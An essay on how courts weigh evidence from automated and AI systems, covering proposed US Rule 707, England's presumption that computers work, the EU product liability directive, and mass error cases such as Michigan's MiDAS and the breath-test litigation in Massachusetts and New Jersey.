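Excluding a system's output suits cases like *Chubbs*, where prosecutors still had an older, weaker DNA match after the trial judge excluded TrueAllele's result. If TrueAllele was right, the jury would have lost strong evidence, but the trial could have gone ahead. In the lyrics case, however, a judge who excluded Claude's answers because they vary too much would in effect be ruling for Anthropic.

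When a court admits evidence with a warning, jurors must work out for themselves how much to discount it. If they hear only that a face-recognition match may be mistaken, they can't tell whether it is nearly certain or little better than a guess. The written warnings that Wisconsin requires after *Loomis* have the same weakness, since they give reasons for caution but no error rate. A useful warning would state the error rate and describe the test used to measure it, or say that nobody has measured the rate.

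### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires experts to show that any AI they relied on is reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply when the witness isn't an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a person who ran a face-recognition program but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how it works. In a starker example, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

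The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap. Under that version, if a human witness would have had to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements to give the same conclusion, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if it met those requirements too. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments". The party offering the output would have to show that it was probably reliable, and the jury would not see it if nobody could show this.

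The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI conclusions offered without an expert. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert. But if an AI tool searches the copy for patterns and infers who the owner's associates are, it is doing an expert's work. Some critics feared the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who had advised on the draft, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

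The Justice Department said the problem had not yet arisen in court, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. It is hard to say whether the department or the defenders are right, because when a witness reports an AI conclusion and nobody objects, the judge makes no ruling. A search of published decisions would therefore miss the cases that worry the defenders most.

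The wording also drew criticism from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, which pointed out that "machine-generated" could literally cover a computer printout. NACDL (2026), the criminal defence lawyers' association, urged the committee to pause even though its members' clients stood to gain from a reliability test.

Other opponents worried about cost. According to Lexvisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses, some commenters warned of "excessive satellite litigation", meaning hearings about side issues that delay the main case. The law firm Proskauer reports a related fear that the need for technical experts would favour the richer side. The burden on judges might be modest. If one in 100 of the year's 359,059 new federal civil cases needed a half-day hearing, the hearings would take about 1,800 court days, or between two and three days for each judgeship.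 But an expert for that half day might cost a party with a small claim more than the claim is worth.

### The revised draft and the October meeting

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members preferred a redraft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires advance notice to the other side. Under it, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to show that the output was reliable, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. These changes were large enough to need another round of public comment. The committee wanted advice from engineers and trial lawyers before starting one, so it put off the decision until October.

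Under the redraft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but a party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. That seems right in principle. Doctors similarly rely on some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

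However, the studies have to test the system on the kind of task it was used for. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 1,000. That may be accurate enough for comparing a suspect with one picture, but a search of a million photographs would produce about 1,000 false matches. The note tells judges to consider whether the tests resembled the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

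Another problem is that the redraft lets a party use an expert to satisfy the judge and then present the output to the jury without one. Before the October meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents mainly corporate defendants and their lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the other side could meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The note suggests that the judge warn jurors that such evidence can be wrong, but a warning is a poor substitute for questioning someone who knows the system. It would be safer to make the expert available at trial whenever the other side asks.

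The committee was due to meet in Boston on October 15 to discuss Rule 707 and a possible rule on deepfakes, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Rule 707 now looks unlikely to take effect soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, partly because of the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) already put any version more than three years from taking effect. Ontario may move faster. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to have draft wording on AI-generated evidence in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

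Rule 707 would do little for most people suing AI companies. Publishers, for example, offer a verse from Claude's logs to show what Claude wrote, which is not the kind of conclusion an expert would give. The rule would also change little in TrueAllele cases where an expert presents the results, because Rule 702 already applies to that testimony.

### England's presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical as computers became more common and complicated, and Parliament repealed it. The courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the machine was reliable.

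The presumption saves much time when nobody has a real reason to doubt the machine, but it is unfair when only one side can find out whether such a reason exists. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on the Post Office's Horizon system. In 2010, a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, although her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault and asked for more of its records. Fujitsu held the error records that later persuaded the judge in the civil case.

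The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

The presumption wasn't the only cause of these convictions. Fujitsu employees gave evidence for the prosecution that supported Horizon, and a mistaken witness can easily satisfy a test like the old requirement, so it might not have stopped many of the cases. Better disclosure would probably have helped more. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists recommended something like this to the government in 2020. Under their proposal, a party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known faults, changes and security audits. The party would have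 to prove that the computer was reliable only if those records raised doubts.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates and leaving out material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. Excluding photographs and messages would avoid thousands of pointless disputes. The case for excluding breath tests is weaker, because a software fault in New Jersey's Alcotest could push a driver's reading over the limit. The consultation closed in April, and by the end of 2025 the government had not replaced the presumption.

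The American committee's draft rule on deepfakes has a similar weakness. A party who says a recording is fake would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and only then would the other side have to prove that it was probably genuine. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could meet that requirement if the best fakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter answered that there may be other signs, such as which device the file came from. That is a fair answer if the challenger can examine the device, but a challenger may be unable to, just as the subpostmasters couldn't examine Fujitsu's records.

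### The EU's presumption that a product was defective

The EU has moved in the opposite direction for people injured by products. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But Articles 9 and 10 make this easier when the manufacturer has the evidence.

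Suppose a household robot knocks down an elderly man and breaks his hip. Under Article 9, he has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present complicated material in an understandable form. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the man, perhaps the robot itself.

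If the company doesn't disclose the logs as ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume this if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the fall, or that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of that defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

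Article 10(4) applies when the company has handed over everything and the answer is still unclear. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble adds that the claimant needn't explain how the AI works or how its workings make proof harder.

The effect of Article 10(4) will depend heavily on what "likely" means. If it means more than 50 per cent, the article adds little in Ireland, where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. The same reading would considerably lower the standard of proof for claimants in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide what the word means.

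The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover copyright, discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither the music publishers suing Anthropic nor a rejected job applicant could use it. The European Commission had proposed a separate law that would have made some other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

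Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025, and the cabinet approved a bill that December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. But judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

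Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule or presumptions. A substantial modification can bring an old product under the new rules. Because developers update AI products so often, courts may have to decide how much a model has to change before it counts as substantially modified.

### Assuming the worst about withheld evidence

In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a piece of jewellery and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The court could not value stones it had never seen, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them. The goldsmith could have corrected a mistaken valuation at any time by producing the stones, which is the best justification for an adverse inference.

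The same reasoning applies to a developer that has the logs and won't produce them. If it disobeys a court order to produce them, Civil Rule 37(b) lets an American federal judge treat the disputed facts as established. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to hide anything, though Rule 37(e) requires proof of intent for its harshest sanctions over lost data.

An inference from withheld logs is most useful to a claimant who already has some evidence. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a chatbot gave a user dangerous advice. If developers with damaging logs withhold them 60 per cent of the time, and those with harmless logs do so 20 per cent of the time, a refusal to produce the logs triples the odds and raises the chance to 67 per cent, so the claimant wins. If the chance had started at 10 per cent, the same refusal would raise it to 25 per cent, which isn't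 enough to win.

A developer's refusal to give access reveals much less if it refuses in every case. Cybergenetics has resisted unrestricted disclosure of TrueAllele's code for years, so its refusal in one defendant's case is weak evidence that the result in that case was wrong. A judge might still want to penalise the refusal to encourage disclosure, but should be open about doing so. Telling jurors that the code was probably faulty would mislead them about the evidence.

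In criminal cases, the developer is usually not a party, and prosecutors may not have the code. Excluding the system's output is then a more direct response than asking jurors to draw conclusions from the developer's refusal to disclose the code.

### Houston forbids reliance on scores nobody could check

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. The district used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district didn't check the scores, and SAS kept the code and formulas secret. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

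The teachers' union and several teachers sued in federal court. Their expert got access to the code under a protective order but couldn't replicate even one teacher's score. This suggests that an ordinary teacher, with a few weeks to appeal and no access to the code, had no chance of replicating their own score. The scores may still have been correct, since tight restrictions on access can also prevent an expert from repeating a calculation.

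In May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. The US Constitution requires a public employer to give people fair procedures before taking away a job they have a legal right to keep. Smith thought the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. But he didn't think SAS had to publish its code. He wrote that the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

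The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

Smith's approach avoided the most difficult technical question, which was whether EVAAS was accurate. SAS could keep its secrets and still sell the program for other uses. If the scores were accurate, though, the district lost a way to identify weak teachers, and pupils may have been worse off as a result. An independent body that could recalculate disputed scores might have protected the teachers without depriving the district of that information.

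Eric Loomis made a similar constitutional argument against his COMPAS scores and lost, partly because he could check the answers used to calculate them. The argument also works only against public bodies, so a worker dismissed by a private employer over a secret score would need to rely on a statute or a contract.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

| Rule | Who pays when the rule gets it wrong? | What it encourages |
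|---|---|---|
| Exclude the output | The party offering it, if the system was right | Testing the system before trial |
| Admit it with a warning | Either side, depending on how much jurors discount it | Little, unless the warning includes an error rate |
| Presume the system worked | The person challenging a faulty system | Keeping fault records out of sight |
| Presume it was defective | The manufacturer of a sound product | Keeping good logs and disclosing them |
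| Draw an adverse inference | A party that withheld harmless evidence | Obeying disclosure orders |
| Forbid reliance | The organisation using an accurate system, and anyone it helped | Buying systems that outsiders can check |

Whether a court should trust the system depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly trusting it and wrongly rejecting it do equal harm, the court should trust it when the chance of a fault is below 50 per cent. If wrongly trusting it could convict an innocent person, and that is ten times as bad as losing valid evidence, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. Presuming that a computer works may therefore be tolerable in a dispute over a phone bill but wrong in a theft trial, even if the computer is equally reliable in both.

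In the hardest cases, nobody can estimate the chance of a fault. It then makes sense to ask who could most easily have prevented the uncertainty. A chatbot developer can record the model version and settings with little effort, while a user can't record them at all. That is a good reason to place the risk of missing records on the developer, at least where it should have foreseen that the records would matter.

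An employer that bought its screening software from another company is less able to keep such records. But before signing the contract, it could have insisted on access to them and on the right to have an outsider test the software.

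## Handling thousands of cases about the same system

An automated system can make the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, but courts normally hear cases one at a time, each with its own parties and evidence. If every person affected has to prove the fault again, most never will, and those who try may get different answers about the same system.

### MiDAS: false accusations of fraud in Michigan

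Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. In many cases, the system made the fraud finding with no human involvement. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt after the state seized their wages and tax refunds.

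Few of the people accused of fraud in these Michigan cases appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), 4,955 cases were resolved on appeal, while in another 62,784 the person had not appealed. The agency eventually reviewed all 62,784. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator, or about 44,000 findings in total. The better-known error rate of 93 per cent covers only the first 20,000 or so computer-only cases that the agency reviewed (Associated Press, 2017).

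These reversals help answer a question *Lokken* left open, whether people who don't appeal have weaker cases. In August 2015, the agency took back 8,500 MiDAS cases that were waiting for a hearing. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff upheld 582 of the first 7,328 they reviewed, or 8 per cent. The computer-only findings that nobody had appealed were wrong almost as often. That is a reason to check UnitedHealth's denials, though it doesn't show that the same is true of them.

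The agency said that most people whose cases it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. In other cases, the agency's method was at fault. It had averaged people's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost their job appeared to earn $500 a week for all 13. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of 6,872 reversals to this practice. One early ruling that averaged wages can't prove fraud could have settled almost 5,000 of those cases.

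A court could also have found the problem with a small sample. If reviewers had checked 400 randomly chosen computer-only findings and reversed 85 per cent, the margin of error would have been about 3.5 percentage points. At two hours a case, the work would have taken 800 hours. The sample couldn't have shown which findings were right, but it would have justified suspending every computer-only finding until the agency proved it.

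Redress took much longer. Bridge Michigan reported that a federal lawsuit settlement required the agency to review every fraud case the computer had generated. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action, filed in 2015, sought compensation for the wider harm. A court approved a $20 million settlement of that suit in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

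Carr puts the class at about 3,000 people, while a news report in the AI Incident Database mentions a list of about 8,100 who might be eligible. Either way, most of those accused got nothing from this settlement. It covered only people whose property the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015, because Michigan gives people six months to notify the state of such a claim. The people MiDAS harmed first were therefore the most likely to be excluded.

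### Four ways to decide a question once

One judge handles the pretrial work in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI. That judge's orders on ChatGPT's logs apply across the combined cases, so OpenAI doesn't have to fight about the same records in every court. The suits remain separate, and any not resolved before trial normally return to their original courts to be tried.

In a class action, one judgment can bind thousands of people who never appear in court. Chang argues that most copyright classes seeking actual damages from AI developers can't qualify, because a court would have to ask, for each work, whether the developer used it, how it affected the model, and what harm resulted. She suggests certifying a class for a single shared question, such as whether a developer trained its model only on works in the public domain, and leaving the other questions for later.

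A court can certify a wider class if it can use good records to answer the individual questions. In July 2025, a federal judge did so in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about pirated books, where lists of the downloaded files helped identify whose books were involved. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

In criminal cases, one judge can hold a single reliability hearing for many defendants. Courts can also choose a test case and pause the others until it is decided.

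| Method | What the court decides once | Whom the decision binds | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined pretrial proceedings | Access to evidence, and often expert disputes and legal questions | The parties to the combined suits | A trial for each suit that survives |
| Class action | Questions with the same answer for every member | Members, except those who validly opt out | Sometimes each member's losses |
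| Reliability hearing | Whether the system's output is usable as evidence | The two sides in the joined cases | Guilt or liability on the other evidence |
| Test case | One person's whole case | Its parties, and lower courts on points of law | The facts of everyone else's case |

A factual finding normally can't bind someone who had no chance to contest it. This favors claimants in American civil cases, because a federal court may let new claimants rely on an earlier finding against a developer, but the developer can't use a finding in its favor against people who weren't involved in the earlier case.

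The developer therefore has a good reason to settle any case it expects to lose. Cen and colleagues observe that cases have often settled after court-ordered disclosure exposed clear flaws in a system. A settlement pays the claimant but leaves the next one without a finding to rely on.

### Massachusetts: one hearing for 599 cases

In 2015, Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, ruled that drivers could challenge the science behind breath tests, which judges had until then admitted without question. Its opinion in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) describes how the courts then combined 535 cases from the District Court with 64 from Boston under the name *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, and put thousands of others on hold. All 599 concerned the Alcotest 9510, a newer model than the one New Jersey examined in *Chun*.

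Judge Robert Brennan heard ten days of expert evidence and ruled in February 2017. He found that the machine could give reliable results, but that the state police office responsible for certifying each machine had no written procedure until September 2014. Until then, staff had learned it by "word of mouth around the lab". Brennan presumed that results from machines certified before that date were unreliable, but let prosecutors try to prove that a particular machine had been properly calibrated. He allowed results from machines certified later.

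That exception led to many individual hearings, one of which exposed a much bigger problem. In August 2017, a judge found that the office had withheld records of a machine failing its certification tests. The office had given the *Ananias* defendants 1,976 worksheets, of which only 11 recorded a failed calibration. It had intentionally held back another 432 that did. Including these raises the share of failures from 0.6 per cent to 18 per cent. The office's supervisor considered them irrelevant because no machine went into use until it passed, but an expert assessing the machines would want to know why so many attempts had failed.

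In January 2019, Brennan extended the exclusion until the office improved its disclosure and made a credible application for outside accreditation. The exclusion ultimately covered tests from June 2011 to April 18, 2019. The state agreed to notify about 27,000 people whose cases had ended badly for them.

Lindsay Hallinan was one of the people outside the original 599. In 2013, she admitted the facts of a drunk-driving charge after a reading of 0.23, nearly three times the legal limit. Brennan refused to let her withdraw the admission because she had never requested the records in her own case and so couldn't link the misconduct to it. In April 2023, the high court reversed that decision and ruled that no one in her position had to prove the misconduct again.

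Each person must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about it. Prosecutors can't use the breath test at a new trial, and a new sentence generally can't be harsher than the old one. But Hallinan's first sentence had been unlawfully light, so she risked at least a month's confinement. The court let her reconsider her request.

The court refused to dismiss all 27,000 cases, because prosecutors can also rely on evidence such as how a driver behaved. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) likewise refused to automatically overturn the conviction of a man who had crashed into a house and admitted drinking. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but each defendant's part is difficult. Hallinan needed a sworn statement from her lawyer about advice he had given years earlier, and many people won't be able to get one.

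### New Jersey: one missing thermometer check

*State v. Cassidy* concerned a narrower question, about one step in calibrating the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. To calibrate it, a technician heats a solution containing a known amount of alcohol to 34 degrees Celsius, so that its vapour imitates breath. If the solution is cooler than the technician thinks, its vapour contains too little alcohol, and the machine may then give drivers readings that are too high. New Jersey therefore required technicians to check the temperature with a thermometer traceable to national standards. In October 2015, a supervisor discovered that Sergeant Marc Dennis had been skipping this check.

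The state counted 20,667 cases with readings from machines that Dennis had calibrated. The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the case of one driver, Eileen Cassidy, and in April 2017 appointed a retired judge to investigate whether the missing check made the readings unreliable. Related cases were later put on hold. The judge delivered his report in May 2018, according to New Jersey Courts' *Special Master Report* (2018), and that November the court ruled the affected results inadmissible.

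The court did not find that any particular reading was wrong. According to Courthouse News, the manufacturer's temperature probes couldn't replace the missing check because nobody knew how uncertain their readings were. The court also vacated the conviction of Cassidy, who had died earlier that year.

More than 13,000 of the affected cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to a January order of the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019). The court told the state to notify everyone affected and relaxed the five-year deadline for challenging a conviction, but each driver still had to petition the municipal court that had convicted them. In July 2019, the court assigned four retired judges to these cases. If every convicted driver had filed a petition and each petition took half an hour, the judges would have needed about ten months.

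Finding the drivers proved harder, because officials could match only 19,196 of the 20,667 records to an address and the list itself was incomplete. Thomas Zingis faced a longer sentence for drunk driving because of a 2012 conviction. Prosecutors argued that *Cassidy* didn't affect that conviction, partly because Zingis had never received a notice. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted a 370-page report which found that the state had neither identified nor notified every affected driver.

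Prosecutors must now find a driver's earlier test in a spreadsheet of 236,664 tests and check whether the machine used is on a list of those Dennis calibrated. In the report's example, Zingis's machine was not on the list. A search that takes minutes could have answered a question that reached the state's highest court. New Jersey published the records in February 2025, more than six years after *Cassidy* (Lee, 2025).

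### When a later court relies on an earlier ruling

For six months after the first *Ananias* ruling, Massachusetts courts could presume that tests on machines certified after September 2014 were reliable. The judge had based that ruling on ten days of evidence, which did not include the 432 withheld worksheets. If a court in another state had cited the ruling during those months, it would have repeated the mistake and might never have learned about the correction.

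Citations can also make an examination look more thorough than it was. If ten courts approve a program but nine rely on the first, only one has examined it. The *Pickett* court made this complaint about the TrueAllele rulings. A judge should find out whether the earlier court saw test results for the disputed version and heard from an independent expert.

Even a careful ruling may not apply to the next version of the software. Massachusetts says it began updating the Alcotest 9510's software in October 2022, after both *Ananias* rulings, to reduce blank fields in the records and prevent interruptions in sending data. The update may not have affected the measurements, but a court would need the change records or a new test to know. In New Jersey, the court in *Chun* had approved the older machine on condition that the state recalibrated it regularly, and Dennis undermined its results without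 changing the software.

### What a reusable finding should record

A court that wants others to use its finding should state exactly what it examined. The table gives invented examples for a breath-test machine and a chatbot.

| What to record | Breath-test machine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model and software version | Model name and digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Configuration | Calibration procedure and equipment | System prompt, temperature, filters and web search |
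| Use | Readings close to the legal limit | Ordinary users' requests for the listed songs |
| Test conditions | Solutions used, results and all failed tests | Prompts or sample, definition of copying, and margin of error |
| Missing evidence | Repair records that the office did not produce | Deleted and temporary chats |
| Expiry | The next software change or missed calibration | Any change to the model, system prompt or filters |

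A court doesn't have to start again when a finding expires. The developer could repeat the original tests on the new version under a neutral expert's supervision. Suppose the old version failed 30 of 1,000 tests. If the new one fails 32, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the finding can probably stand. If it fails 60, the court should reexamine the finding. The expert should also add some new tests, because the developer may have corrected only the faults the original tests revealed.

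### Moving the testing out of individual trials

A permanent body could test widely used systems before anyone sues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already does this for face recognition. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. No comparable body appears to test AI systems in general for American courts.

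The cost could be modest. If a review took 300 hours at the $475 an hour that 3M's expert charged, reviewing 20 systems would cost $2.85 million, or $2,850 per dispute if spread over 1,000 disputes. The main objection is that courts may treat the body's approval as final, although approval can't show that the system worked properly in a particular person's case. The body might also hide failures, as the Massachusetts breath-test office did even though it was legally responsible for certifying the machines. A testing body should be independent of both developers and police, publish every failed test, and let people challenge its findings with their own tests.

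The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would create a testing programme at NIST for software used in criminal investigations. It would also stop developers from using trade secrecy to keep such software from defendants. Representative Mark Takano introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. Taxpayers would fund the testing, and defendants would still need experts to examine what they received. Developers object to disclosing their code, though a protective order can reduce the risk of exposure. The bill would not help people with civil claims, such as the families in *Lokken*.

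Publishing validation data would be a cheaper step. In a 2021 draft review, NIST said there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. Laboratories already have much of the data, so the main costs would be removing identifying details and, where necessary, getting consent. Developers can also tune a system to perform well on tests they have seen, so an independent body could keep some of the test cases secret and replace them regularly.

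Claimants can already share expert work in combined lawsuits, and judges can make those who benefit contribute to its cost. The Toyota code review may have cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $8,300 per case if 300 cases shared it. But protective orders often forbid experts to use what they learn in one lawsuit in another. A judge could allow reuse from the start, as long as later experts accept the same secrecy terms. The opposing party in each later case must also be able to question the report's author and repeat the tests, or one expert's mistake could spread to every case.

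Specialist tribunals would change who decides the case. In 2024, British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal, which isn't specific to AI, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discount. He had a screenshot, so nobody needed to examine the model. Harder cases would need technical staff. A small tribunal that regularly hears from the same companies and experts may also come to trust them too much. In the United States, the constitutional right to a jury in many damages suits limits which cases Congress could transfer to such tribunals.

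The American system for vaccine injuries is a partial model for handling many similar claims. A tax on vaccines funds the compensation, and judicial officers called special masters decide the claims. When more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused autism, the special masters heard six test cases and rejected them all. Those decisions didn't formally bind the other families, and claimants who reject the outcome of their own case can still sue in an ordinary court, within limits. A tribunal for AI disputes could also let people reject its decisions and sue, though few would do so over a claim as small as C$812.
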